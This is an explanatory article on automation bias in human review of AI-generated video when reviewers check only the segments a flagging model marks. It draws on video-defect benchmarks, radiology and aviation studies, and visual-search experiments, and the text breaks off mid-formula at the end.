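# Automation bias when reviewers check only model-flagged video segments

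## How reviewers use model flags on generated video

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search and judgement. Early research on it dealt mostly with pilots and cockpit instruments, but it also arises when people check AI-generated video with a model's help. A video-generating model, or generator, can produce more footage than any team can watch, so a second model, the flagging model, scores the footage and marks suspicious segments with flags. Human reviewers then watch the flagged segments and may never watch the rest. If unflagged footage contains a defect, such as an object that vanishes or a fall that defies gravity, it is treated as clean and may be used to train the next generator.

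### Why people review generated video, and what it costs

Some reviews determine whether a video can be released. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla et al., 2026) describes this process at Anoki, a company that generates 15-second product ads from catalogue pages. Reviewers answer six questions about each ad, and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict of approve, edit or reject. The most important question is whether the product matches its catalogue photos. One scene that shows the product incorrectly is enough to reject the ad, though a person can overrule the verdict.

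Benchmark builders ask people to rate generated videos so that they can rank generators or check whether an automatic metric agrees with human ratings. Other teams collect human judgements as training data. Annotators for *VideoScore2* (2025) gave each video whole-number scores from 1 to 5 with short comments, and the scores were used to train a model that rates videos by itself. Annotators for *Verus-Insight* (2026) labelled videos in more detail, recording each defect's category, description and time interval and drawing a box around it in every affected frame. Labels like these can also be used to train a reward model, which scores a generator's outputs while the generator is being trained.

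Detailed labelling takes many times the length of the video. For *RoboGaze* (2026), a study of generated robot videos, annotators labelled 914 clips lasting between 4.9 and 148.9 seconds. They watched each clip once for the gist and again to find possible defects, then reviewed each possible defect at reduced speed to mark its start and end to a tenth of a second. Labelling a clip once this way took roughly 24 times its running time. The project took about 456 annotator-hours, including training and audits, and nearly half of the labelling time went to the 14% of clips longer than 40 seconds.

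Coarser ratings take less time per video, but the total time is still large. Annotators for *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark of generated driving videos, spent about two minutes and eight seconds on each annotation and over 930 hours in total. Raters for *NarrLV* (2025) watched long generated videos in full and took three to six minutes on each, and every pair of videos needed three raters. *SLVMEval* (2026) divided 3,793 comparisons of long videos among 736 crowd workers and set their pay by expected viewing time. In *PlaylistEval*, Islam and Song (2026) work with collections of real video about 100 hours long and state that human feedback does not scale to long video. Having people judge which of two answers about the footage was better cost them about $4.70 per pair, compared with about $0.50 for an automated check.

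Reviewers can reduce the amount of video they watch by checking a sample. *LoCoT2V-Bench* (2025) gave its human annotators 5% of the generated test videos. Model flags are a more promising option because reviewers spend their time on segments where a defect seems likely, but a model then determines what they watch.

### One video, from cutting to label

A clip from the *RoboGaze* benchmark illustrates the steps. In the 44.5-second clip, a two-armed robot has to pick up a glass and place it on a tray. Human annotators found two defects. In one, from 31.1 to 34.1 seconds, the left gripper closes through the rim of the glass, and the glass follows the gripper without contact. The steps below follow published systems, but the suspicion scores are invented.

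Software first cuts the video into segments. The automatic evaluator in *RoboGaze* uses non-overlapping four-second windows, so this clip has twelve, the last one shorter than the rest. (Segment length varies a good deal. *GAZE* (Krishna, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a pipeline for real footage from the data company Centific, uses overlapping 60-second clips by default.) The bad grasp spans the eighth and ninth windows. The flagging model gives every window a suspicion score, for example 0.8 and 0.7 for these two and less than 0.5 for the rest.

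A threshold then turns scores into flags. *RoboGaze* requires a confidence above 0.50, among other conditions, before a finding enters its report. Setting the threshold trades recall, the share of real defects that the model flags, against precision, the share of its flags that mark a real defect. On 120 ad scenes that people had labelled without seeing any model output, Anoki's product-checking model flagged 26 of the 29 defective scenes, a recall of 0.90, and raised 30 false alarms, a precision of 0.46. Agarwaal and colleagues report that a stricter setting would have raised precision to 0.71 but caught only 15 of the 29. They chose the looser setting because a missed defect can reach customers, while a false flag adds a click to the reviewer's work.

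Next the reviewer opens a timeline with the flags on it. In the interface that Krishna and colleagues built, each item shows its start and end, its type, the model's confidence and evidence such as key frames. The reviewer goes through the items in order of priority and accepts each suggestion, adjusts its boundaries or overrides it. In the robot clip, the reviewer starts at about the 28th second, watches the gripper pass through the glass and accepts the flag. The resulting label gives the type of defect, its time span, its severity and a one-sentence description.

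The clip has a second defect. If the flagging model gave the window containing it a score of 0.3, the timeline shows no flag there, and a reviewer who checks only the flagged segments records only one defect.

### Flags only, free playback, or full viewing first

Whether anyone catches that second defect depends on what the reviewer watches besides the flags, and when the flags appear.

Under flags-only review, people watch only the flagged segments, by rule or by habit. The *GAZE* pipeline comes close to this with what it calls "review-by-exception". Its reviewers worked only on a condensed timeline, and the software skipped stretches it classified as uninformative. The footage was real, meant for training models that simulate the physical world, and the flags covered things like personal data, minors, nudity and sudden motion, so the case is evidence about the procedure but little evidence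 about defects in generated video. It is also a vendor's account of its own product, and its numbers are hard to reconcile. The abstract claims a cut of more than 80% in the volume of footage for human review, but the logs of reviewers' time show a saving of about 30% on recordings of one to eight hours. For 15-minute recordings, one passage reports no saving and another reports about a third. As a quality check, a second reviewer blindly judges a fixed share of accepted items, but these come only from items already on the timeline, so the check cannot cover stretches with no items.

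With free playback, the reviewer sees the flags from the start and may play anything else. The reviewer decides how much unflagged footage to watch, but the flags tend to draw attention away from it. Anoki's review page is a stricter version. It shows the findings throughout, but the reviewer can submit only after nearly all of the ad has played and every finding has a thumbs up or a thumbs down. This ensures that the ad is played, but not that the reviewer searches for problems the model missed. The flags did not save time here either. On the same 60 ads, Agarwaal and colleagues measured a median review time of 4.1 minutes with findings shown and 2.9 minutes with findings hidden. Watching a 15-second video takes less time than voting on its findings, so the argument that flags save time depends on long footage.

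In the most cautious arrangement, the reviewer watches the whole video and notes any defects before seeing the model's flags. The flags then give the reviewer a second chance to catch defects missed on the first pass.

Radiologists have worked with the same choices for decades and have names for them. Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023) describe three in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a statement from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging. Software is a second reader if it switches on after the radiologist has read the scan, and a concurrent reader if its results are available during the reading. If the radiologist checks only the software's output, the software is a first reader, which amounts to flags-only review. No first-reader system was licensed for clinical use at the time, but the statement raises the concern that junior doctors on call might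 use other systems that way.

Second-reader use requires two rounds of reading. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, a study from a British lung-screening trial, suggests that this may be why radiologists were slow to adopt the software, and adds that it led to interest in concurrent reading. Measurements of the extra time are poor. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of radiologists looking for lung nodules on CT scans. Software help raised the share of nodules found by a factor of about 1.39. Second-reader use added some 78 seconds per case and concurrent use saved about 11, but both intervals include zero, and the one for concurrent use runs from roughly 500 seconds saved to 476 added. It is therefore unclear which is faster, and Singh and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

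### Omission and commission errors

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two ways automation bias usually shows. A person fails to act because the system gave no alert, or follows a system that is wrong. In video review, an omission error is a defect missed because the model did not flag it, as when the reviewer never finds the robot's second mistake. A commission error is a defect recorded where none exists because the model flagged one, as when a reviewer accepts a flag on a good grasp.

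Omission errors are harder to find afterwards than commission errors because they leave no label. After a commission error, a colleague can open the labelled segment and disagree.

Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to organisations and technical design as well as to users. A rule that reviewers check only flagged segments is an organisational choice, because management has decided in advance to treat unflagged segments as clear. A reviewer can follow the rule perfectly, stay alert all day, and still miss everything outside the flags, so it would be unfair to blame every omission error on carelessness.

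### How many defects each arrangement finds

A short formula separates what the model contributes from what the reviewer contributes. Let s be the flagging model's recall and f the reviewer's chance of recognising a flagged defect. Let w be the share of unflagged footage that the reviewer watches, and u the chance of recognising an unflagged defect while watching it. Model and reviewer together then find this share of all defects:

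D = s·f + (1 − s)·w·u

The first term covers flagged defects. The second covers defects the model missed, which the reviewer can find only by playing that part of the video and noticing the fault. The value of w is 0 for flags-only review, 1 for full viewing, and in between for free playback. The formula assumes that the unflagged footage people choose to watch contains a proportional share of the missed defects. When full viewing comes first, f covers both times the reviewer sees a flagged defect.

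In an example with invented numbers, a batch of generated video has 20,000 segments, of which 1,000 are defective. The model flags 800 of the defective segments (s = 0.8) and 10% of the 19,000 clean ones, for 1,900 false flags and 2,700 flags in total. Reviewers recognise 90% of flagged defects (f = 0.9) and 60% of unflagged ones (u = 0.6). For comparison, radiologists without software help found between 21% and 73% of nodules in the studies that Singh and colleagues collected.

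| Arrangement | Segments watched | Defects found | Watched but missed | Never watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full viewing, no flags | 20,000 | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Flags-only review | 2,700 | 720 | 80 | 200 |
| Free playback, a quarter of unflagged footage watched | 7,025 | 750 | 100 | 150 |
| Full viewing plus flags | 20,000 | 840 | 160 | 0 |

Flags-only review finds 120 more defects than unaided viewing, and reviewers watch only 13.5% of the footage. If each segment lasted four seconds, they would watch three hours of video instead of 22. A manager who compared only these two rows would have good reason to choose flags-only review.

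Flags-only review beats unaided viewing only when s·f is larger than 0.6, the share of defects that reviewers find by themselves. With f at 0.9, the model's recall s has to exceed two thirds. At a recall of 0.6, flags-only review would find 540 defects, and the team would find more by switching the flags off and watching everything, if it had the resources.

Even at a recall of 0.8, 200 defects lie in the 17,300 segments that nobody opened, and reviewing the flagged segments more carefully cannot find them. With w at 0, D can never exceed s, so even a perfect reviewer would find only 800 defects, and adding a second or third reviewer to check the same flags would not raise that limit. Reviewers who watch the full video also miss defects, 160 of them even with the flags' help, but a sharper or better-rested reviewer could still catch any of them.

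The average can also hide a loss on one type of defect. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 defects are vanishing objects, which the model catches 95% of the time, and 200 are falls that violate gravity, which it catches 20% of the time. Its overall recall is still 0.8, and flags-only review still finds 720 defects. But only 36 of those are gravity defects, while people watching the whole batch without flags would have found 120.

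## What flagging models catch and miss in generated video

The flagging model in the last example had a recall of 0.8. Some real models do better on a narrow question. Anoki's model, for example, found 90% of the scenes that showed a product incorrectly. An open-ended search is much harder. In the tests for *Verus-Insight*, models had to report anything wrong with a clip, and the best one found 32% of the defects that people had marked in one set of videos and 55% in another. A defect can be missed at any step between the raw frames and the reviewer's timeline.

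### From frames to flags

Most flagging models process only some of a video's frames. Software samples these frames either at regular intervals or from each position of a window that slides along the video. *Artifact-Bench* (Tang, Shi et al., 2026) gave models five frames per second by default. If frames are g seconds apart, a defect that lasts d seconds, where d is less than g, has a d/g probability of appearing in a frame. At five frames per second, frames are 0.2 seconds apart, so a glitch that lasts 0.1 seconds has a 50% chance of falling between them.

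The less often a model samples frames, the longer the events it can miss. In one clip from *Verus-Insight*, a wooden plank rises off the ground on its own and stands upright between 7.25 and 7.75 seconds. At one frame per second, a model would receive a frame of the plank lying flat at 7 seconds and one of it standing upright at 8, but none of it rising.

Adding frames does not always help. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro at one, five and ten frames per second on a mix of real clips and generated clips with clear physical glitches. They measured performance with Youden's J, which is the share of faulty clips flagged as unrealistic (recall) minus the share of real clips flagged (the false-flag rate), so a model that guesses scores zero. On third-person clips, J fell from 13.7 points to 8.1 as the frame rate rose, while untrained human viewers reached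 24.9. Extra reasoning before the answer added about two points at most for the two other models tested.

*MotionInsight* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation for why models miss small faults, such as a distorted finger. Background fills most of each frame, so a small fault is easily diluted when a model condenses the image. The paper's system adds motion data. It outlines one object, tracks points on it through the video and estimates the camera's movement separately, so that a jump in the object's path stands out. This works only for the chosen object. If the user doesn't name one, a model first picks the prominent moving objects, and a fault in the background may never be scored.

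Scoring comes next. Yoo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *PhysTrace*, use two-second windows that start one second apart, with 60 frames from each. For every window, a multimodal language model, which takes video as well as text, generates one description of what is visible and another of what should be visible given earlier events. A second model turns the window and the expected description into vectors, v and p, and computes their cosine similarity:

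a = (v · p) / (‖v‖ ‖p‖)

A low value means the footage does not match the expectation, for example when a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. The system picks the window with the lowest value as the most likely place for a violation.

Expectations depend on a record of earlier windows. With that record, the system Yoo and colleagues tested correctly told physically possible videos from impossible ones in 67.2% of pairs. When they removed the record, accuracy fell to 50.4%, which is no better than chance. A model that scores each window by itself therefore misses most defects that contradict something earlier in the video.

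The system may still miss gradual changes. After a violation, it can add the changed state to its record, so later windows match again. This helps locate the start of a sudden change, but if a face changes slightly in every window, the expected face may change with it. The system can also miss contradictions between distant scenes, because its record is text and keeps only details that the model classed as new and relevant. If the record omits a scar in the first scene, the scar's absence in the ninth will not lower the score.

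A flagging model that scores only the frames cannot detect a voice that continues after the speaker's lips have closed. Zhang and colleagues removed the audio from all their clips because they were studying visible glitches.

The last steps turn the scores into a list of flags. Suppose higher scores mean more suspicion, and the windows starting at seconds 4, 5 and 6 score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the software flags all three and merges them into one flag from second 4 to second 8. Merging saves the reviewer from opening the same event three times, but it can put two separate defects under one flag, and a reviewer who finds the first may move on before finding the second.

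Some interfaces then show only the highest-scoring flags. The version of PhysTrace that Yoo and colleagues tested shows just one interval per video. The 96 generated clips in the benchmark for *Verus-Insight* contain 326 marked defects, so one flag per clip could point to at most 29% of them unless defects overlapped in time.

### Judging a video and finding the moment

In many benchmarks, models judge each video as a whole. Tang and colleagues tested 19 models and four human experts on three tasks, with 1,100 questions drawn from 1,350 videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model at telling real videos from generated ones, with 74.0% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the experts. When the task was to pick the more realistic of two generated videos, the best model scored 53.1%, barely better than chance, and the experts scored 86.4%.

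The third task is closer to a reviewer's job. The model had to select all the defects present in a video from a list of six. No model averaged above 9.8%, while the experts scored 80.3%. Naming two of three defects earned no credit for models or experts, so these scores don't measure recall. Newer models score only slightly higher on the same task; *Verus-Insight* reports 12.0% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 11.4% for GPT-5.5. None of the three tasks tests whether a model can identify when a defect occurs.

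A team reviewing its own generator's output already knows the video is generated, so a real-or-generated verdict is useless to it. Accurate verdicts are also weak evidence that a model can find defects. The benchmark for *Verus-Insight* tests both verdicts and defect-finding on 96 real and 96 generated clips. In the results below, accuracy is the average of the scores on real and generated clips.

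| Model | Real-or-generated accuracy | Recall of marked defects | Precision of reported defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.1% | 32.4% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.0% | 29.9% | 25.7% |
| Verus-Insight | 89.1% | 15.0% | 17.1% |
| VideoVeritas | 79.2% | 7.5% | 4.1% |

The Verus-Insight model tied with GPT-5.5 on verdicts but found fewer than half as many defects. When its developers trained a version without the explicit list of things to check in each video, verdict accuracy rose to 90.6%, but the F1 score for defects, which combines precision and recall, fell from 16.0 to 13.8. A developer who compared the two versions only on verdicts would have picked the one that was worse at flagging defects.

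The recall figures count a defect as found if the model described the same fault on the same object, whatever time it gave, so they do not measure whether it found the right moment. Another language model decided which descriptions matched, and how often people would agree with it was not measured. Precision may be somewhat better than it looks, because annotators marked the salient defects and a model could have reported a real one that they left out.

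Zhang and colleagues compared ten models with 16 untrained viewers, who made over 12,000 judgements. The viewers' J ranged from 24.9 to 37.1 points on third-person clips, depending on the generator, and from 48.4 to 61.8 on first-person clips. The highest J for any model was 19.1 on third-person clips and 9.8 on first-person clips. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed over 74% of the faulty third-person clips and 90% of the faulty first-person ones. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

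Zhang and colleagues also had trained annotators record the times of defects to a tenth of a second, but they illustrate the models' timing errors with examples and do not score them. In one clip, the annotators marked water spraying from ice without a cause and ice that grew as it melted. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a nonexistent shadow fault, at the wrong time. A reviewer who followed a flag like that would be checking footage with no defect.

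Yoo and colleagues directly measured how well systems locate a violation in time. They used IntPhys2, a set of paired clips from simulated scenes, each about 10.6 seconds long. One clip in each pair shows a physically possible event and the other an impossible one. They marked when the violation happens in 499 impossible clips and named the resulting dataset IntPhys2-Timing. They tested localisation on eight of its 16 categories, leaving out those with cluttered scenes, heavy occlusion or other ambiguities. A system scored a hit if its chosen one-second interval overlapped the marked violation. PhysTrace hit 70.3% to 77.4% of the time, depending on the language model inside it. A multimodal model asked to rate each window for violations hit 38.9% of the time, or 60.4% when given a record of earlier windows.

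Those results are encouraging, but the test is easier than review. Every clip contained a violation, so the system never had to decide whether to raise a flag. A random choice would also be right sometimes, especially when a violation lasts several seconds. The clips also came from simulations, whose faults may differ from those in generated video. When Yoo and colleagues applied PhysTrace to clips that six video generators had partly reconstructed, it classed between 56.3% and 62.5% of them as impossible across all settings. The share that human raters classed as impossible ranged from 47.4% to 70.3%, so the system missed much of the variation that people saw.

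Other datasets locate the defect in space. Zhan and colleagues had three annotators rate one named object in each of 6,879 videos and choose from 12 causes of failure. On the hardest prompts, real videos averaged 4.81 for physical plausibility and the best generator, Sora 2, averaged 3.51. Their evaluator outputs scores and an explanation for that object, so a reviewer knows what to watch but not necessarily when. A cause counts only if all three annotators chose it, so the human labels also omit any cause that one annotator overlooked.

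*GeneVA* (Kang, Silva and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on boxes that crowd workers had drawn around defects. Its average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 0.13 out of 1, even though a predicted box needed only a 25% overlap with the human one. Without neighbouring frames as input, the score fell to 0.10. The task was hard even with thousands of labelled examples, but the videos came from older generators, so the result is a poor guide to current systems.

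### Misses cluster by kind of defect

Results from Yoo and colleagues suggest that unflagged footage differs from flagged footage in its mix of defects, not only in their number. If misses were random, the mix would be the same. IntPhys2 covers four principles: objects persist when hidden (permanence), keep their shape and colour (immutability), move without sudden jumps (continuity) and do not pass through each other (solidity). The table gives, for each kind of violation, the percentage of cases in which a system found the right moment.

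| System | Permanence | Immutability | Continuity | Solidity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct window ratings, no record | 27.6 | 36.0 | 44.7 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| Direct window ratings, with record | 60.5 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 60.4 |
| PhysTrace with GPT-5.4 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 76.3 | 58.9 | 70.3 |
| PhysTrace with Qwen3.8-27B | 61.8 | 86.7 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 73.1 |
| PhysTrace with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.4 | 94.7 | 78.9 | 64.3 | 77.4 |

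Without a record of earlier windows, the rating method did worst on permanence. A window with a missing object looks normal unless something shows that the object should be there. Adding the record more than doubled the hit rate for permanence but raised the rate for solidity by only seven points. The design of a flagging model therefore affects which defects it misses as well as how many.

PhysTrace with Gemini has the best overall rate, but it misses 36% of solidity violations, compared with 5% of immutability violations. It also does worse on solidity than the Qwen version, so a team that switched from Qwen to Gemini because of the overall rate might miss more clips of objects passing through walls. The comparison between versions is uncertain, because the percentages imply only 56 solidity clips and a difference of four hits. The gap between solidity and immutability within the Gemini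 version is much larger.

Flagging models also seem to have more trouble with slow or gentle physical processes. On third-person clips from one generator, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could barely tell faulty clips of such processes from real ones, but did better with fast or violent events. This suggests that they are more likely to miss liquid creeping uphill than a badly rendered explosion.

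Models and people find different things difficult. Tang and colleagues had experts sort the videos into three levels of difficulty. Human accuracy at telling real videos from generated ones fell from 95.6% at the easiest level to 90.1% at the hardest, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 68.4% to 77.2%. The paper's examples of failure include a paddle that passes through a boat's hull in a small part of the frame and two footballs that become one and then two again. The paper gives no scores by type of defect, so the examples do not show how common each failure is.

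Models miss some defects because their checks don't cover them. The Verus-Insight model missed a plank that lifts by itself because it checked a chicken's anatomy and the shape of a barn instead. It still classed the video as fake because of a different anomaly. In another clip, a potter's fingers merge with the clay. VideoVeritas described the contact but classed it as normal for wet clay. *Verus-Insight* found that even when its model's checks covered a marked defect, the model reported the defect only 55% of the time on the paper's own benchmark.

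Clustering makes overall recall a poor basis for choosing a flagging model. In the earlier example of a batch with 800 vanishing objects and 200 falls that violate gravity, suppose model A catches 95% of the vanishing objects and 20% of the falls, while model B catches 80% of each. Both catch 800 of the 1,000 defects, but A misses 40 vanishing objects and 160 falls, while B misses 160 vanishing objects and 40 falls. A team that watches only the segments A flags could easily conclude that its generator handles gravity well.

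A second flagging model helps only to the extent that it flags events the first one missed. Running A twice would leave the same 160 falls unflagged. If B's misses were independent of A's, B would flag 128 of those falls.

People miss some faults too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, untrained viewers were better at noticing faults in rigid motion and in objects that bend or break than faults involving light or heat. A reviewer could therefore miss a wrong reflection even in footage they watched.

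### Choosing the threshold

The table compares different thresholds for the example of 20,000 four-second segments, 1,000 of which are defective. The middle row uses the earlier setting, and all numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Defects flagged | False flags | Precision | Footage to watch | Defects left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 600 | 380 | 61% | 1.1 hours | 400 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 1,900 | 30% | 3 hours | 200 |
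| 0.3 | 950 | 7,600 | 11% | 9.5 hours | 50 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 brings 200 more defects to the reviewers but gives them 1,720 extra segments to check, or about nine per additional defect. Lowering it further to 0.3 adds 39 segments for each additional defect. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends, as it did at Anoki, on how serious a missed defect is. Zhan and colleagues train their evaluator to favor strictness by reducing its reward more for scoring a video too high than for scoring it too low by the same amount.

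A published hit rate may be a poor guide to performance at the threshold used in practice. Yoo and colleagues suggest a threshold for PhysTrace, which would then report a violation only when the lowest similarity in a video is 0.16 or less. It would miss any impossible clip above that value, so the threshold could lower the hit rate but not raise it.

Lowering the threshold also does little for clustered misses. If a model's scores for impossible falls have the same distribution as its scores for clean footage, it will flag both at the same rate. A threshold that flags 10% of clean segments would then catch 10% of the falls, and catching 80% of the falls would mean flagging 80% of the clean segments. Lowering the threshold works for defects that score above most clean footage but below the current threshold. To catch the others, the team needs a different model or people who watch unflagged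 footage.

### Long videos

Most of this evidence comes from very short clips. Zhang and colleagues showed viewers clips of four to eight seconds, the IntPhys2 videos last under 11 seconds, and those in the benchmark for *Verus-Insight* run from about 5 to 15 seconds. The *RoboGaze* clips are longer, up to two and a half minutes, but they show robots at work. Flags save the most time on long footage, but these tests provide little evidence of how well the models work on it.

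Several of the losses should grow as videos get longer. During its main training, the Verus-Insight model received at most 64 frames per video. For a ten-minute video, that would be about one frame every nine seconds, so the model could miss whole events. A system can avoid this by processing the video in windows, but it then needs to keep a record of the details that will matter minutes later.

More windows also mean more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a clean window has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold and windows are independent. With two-second windows starting every second, a ten-second clip has nine windows and a 9% chance of at least one false flag. A ten-minute video has 599 windows, so a false flag is almost certain, which makes a whole-video verdict based on the most suspicious window useless. A reviewer could easily handle six or so false flags, but if the system shows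 only its top result, any one of hundreds of clean windows may outrank the real defect.

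## Why reviewers stop watching unflagged footage

A flagging model's misses do less harm if reviewers also watch the unflagged footage, but even when they are free to play the whole video, several things discourage them. People who have an aid tend to rely on it to do the searching, and they can stop looking for other defects once they see a flag. Defects are also rarer in the unflagged footage, which makes them easier to overlook. Finally, watching that footage takes time that a reviewer may have good reason to spend on something else.

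### Leaving the search to the aid

In a classic experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors on a flight task in a simulated cockpit with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Both the report and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a magazine account of the published paper, describe a sample of 80 student volunteers in two groups.

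Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They mainly had to keep a moving circle on target with a joystick, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, where it stayed for up to ten seconds. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response, but it did not announce six of the 100 events. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

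On those six events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups had the same gauges and map, so the difference came from having the aid. The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, which does not fit 2.44 misses out of six. This may be a slip, since 65% matches the rate of commission errors (students followed 3.92 of six wrong instructions). Even if 65% were correct, the aided group's miss rate would be 35%, more than ten times the unaided rate.

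The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. That gain justifies keeping it, but the totals don't show that students with the aid did much worse than the others on the events it failed to announce.

On average, students thought the aid announced 81% of events, but it announced 94%, so overestimating the aid doesn't explain the result. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44), and so did those who believed it made them more accurate. These are correlations among 39 people, but they suggest that telling reviewers a flagging model's true recall may not be enough to make them watch unflagged footage, because people can know that an aid misses events and still rely on it instead of searching themselves.

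In a second experiment, Skitka gave the aid to 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce. Omission errors did not change significantly when students shared the monitoring with a partner, saw an on-screen prompt to verify the aid's instructions, or received training that explained both kinds of error. The training did reduce commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

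A likely reason for the difference is that receiving an instruction prompts a person to check it, but nothing prompts a check when the system is silent. A video reviewer told to "always verify the flags" will probably do that and leave the footage between them unchecked. The result for pairs is weaker evidence against adding a second reviewer, because the partners also had to work through 75 multiplication problems.

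*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Labelling could easily be such a task. A reviewer who is choosing a category, setting start and end times and writing a description has less attention left for the footage between flags. If so, labelling flagged defects in detail may weaken the search for unflagged ones, though that is an inference from other kinds of work.

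Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to using "over-reliance" for every case in which people miss what an alerting system missed. They argue that several mechanisms can lead to these misses, and that training or new procedures do not address every one of them. Visual search experiments have isolated one mechanism that has more to do with when people stop looking than with how much they trust the aid.

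### Flags that end the search early

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) asked 163 people to decide whether a display of 12 rotated letters contained a T or only Ls. The letters were faint and appeared on grey noise that imitated breast tissue in a mammogram. A third of the 300 trials included a T. One group worked without help. For the other two groups, a red circle sometimes marked a letter, as detection software might.

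A circle appeared on every trial with a T. It marked the T on 75% of these trials for the group with reliable circles and on 25% for the group with unreliable ones, and it marked an L on the rest. On half of the trials without a T, a circle marked an L.

| Result | No circles | Unreliable circles | Reliable circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all Ts found | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Ts found when the circle marked the T | – | 84% | 89% |
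| Ts found when the circle marked an L | – | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer "absent", circle on an L | – | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |
| Time to answer "absent", no circle | 4.4 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

Reliable circles raised the share of all Ts found by 15 percentage points. But when a circle was in the wrong place, people found only 42% of the Ts, 21 points fewer than people who had no circles. When a circle marked an L and there was no T, they also searched for about a quarter less time than the group without circles. Part of this was a general habit, since they also answered quickly when no circle appeared, but a misplaced circle shortened the search a little further.

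Unreliable circles did no such damage, which the odds help explain. When a reliable circle marked an L, the chance of a T elsewhere was 20%, compared with 43% for an unreliable circle. (Moher and colleagues give 12.5% and 37.5% because they count all trials with a circle, including those where the circle was right.) Participants estimated the chances at 23% and 37%, so they had a fair idea of when it was worth searching further.

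A better flagging model may therefore make people worse at finding the defects it misses, but it can still be the right choice. In the earlier example, free playback with a model recall of 0.8 found 75% of defects. With a recall of 0.9, the model and reviewers together would find 81% even if reviewers watched no unflagged footage.

In the two groups that had circles, every display with a T also had a circle, so the experiment tests misplaced marks. The closest case in video is a clip with a false flag in one place and an unflagged defect in another. Such clips could be common when, as in the running example, 1,900 of 2,700 flags are false. The experiment is less informative about clips that have a defect but no flags.

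*When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012), an earlier eye-tracking study, supports the same conclusion. In two experiments, 47 untrained people searched displays with marks from simulated detection software. According to Moher and colleagues, people were more likely to miss a target when a mark was on something else, and they looked at less of the display when marks were present. Drew explained in AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* that the gain on marked targets roughly cancelled the loss on unmarked ones. Showing the marks only after a first search might reduce these effects, but Drew's team never directly compared this with showing them from the start, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

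Marks on an image do not always cut a radiologist's search short. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 real chest X-rays with boxes meant to look like a model's output, and again without boxes at least two weeks later. With boxes, they took 4.9 seconds longer per image and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lung area. *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2015) reports that marks on CT scans of the colon helped readers notice polyps sooner but also lengthened the reading.

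The X-ray result is less reassuring about unflagged defects than it looks, because the eye-tracking comparison covers only images where the box was in the right place. All three radiologists also had the boxes in the first session, so they may have read faster in the second partly because they were more familiar with the images or the task.

The study included 12 images with a lesion but no box, the closest match to an unflagged defect. One radiologist found 8 of these lesions in the session without boxes but only 2 in the session with them. The other two did slightly better in the session with boxes, improving from 7 to 8 and from 5 to 7. The radiologist whose score fell was also the fastest. In the session with boxes, this radiologist spent a median of 5.2 seconds on correctly marked images and looked at about half of the lung area. The others spent 13 to 15 seconds. Twelve images are too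 few to estimate a rate, but an average across a review team could hide one person who has almost stopped searching outside the flags. Matsumoto and colleagues also cite a larger mammography study in which AI support improved accuracy while readers looked at less of the breast.

### Defects become rarer in what is left

People often miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, and they were much quicker to answer that nothing was there.

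Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. According to the news item *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested mammographers on the same cancers in two settings. The mammographers missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set where it was common. The item adds that this tendency is probably adaptive under most circumstances. People who searched thoroughly for every unlikely thing would not have time for ordinary tasks.

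Flagging creates this situation, because it takes defects out of the footage that remains. The share of unflagged segments that contain a defect is the elusion rate, e. If p is the share of all segments that are defective, s the model's recall and a the share of clean segments it flags, then:

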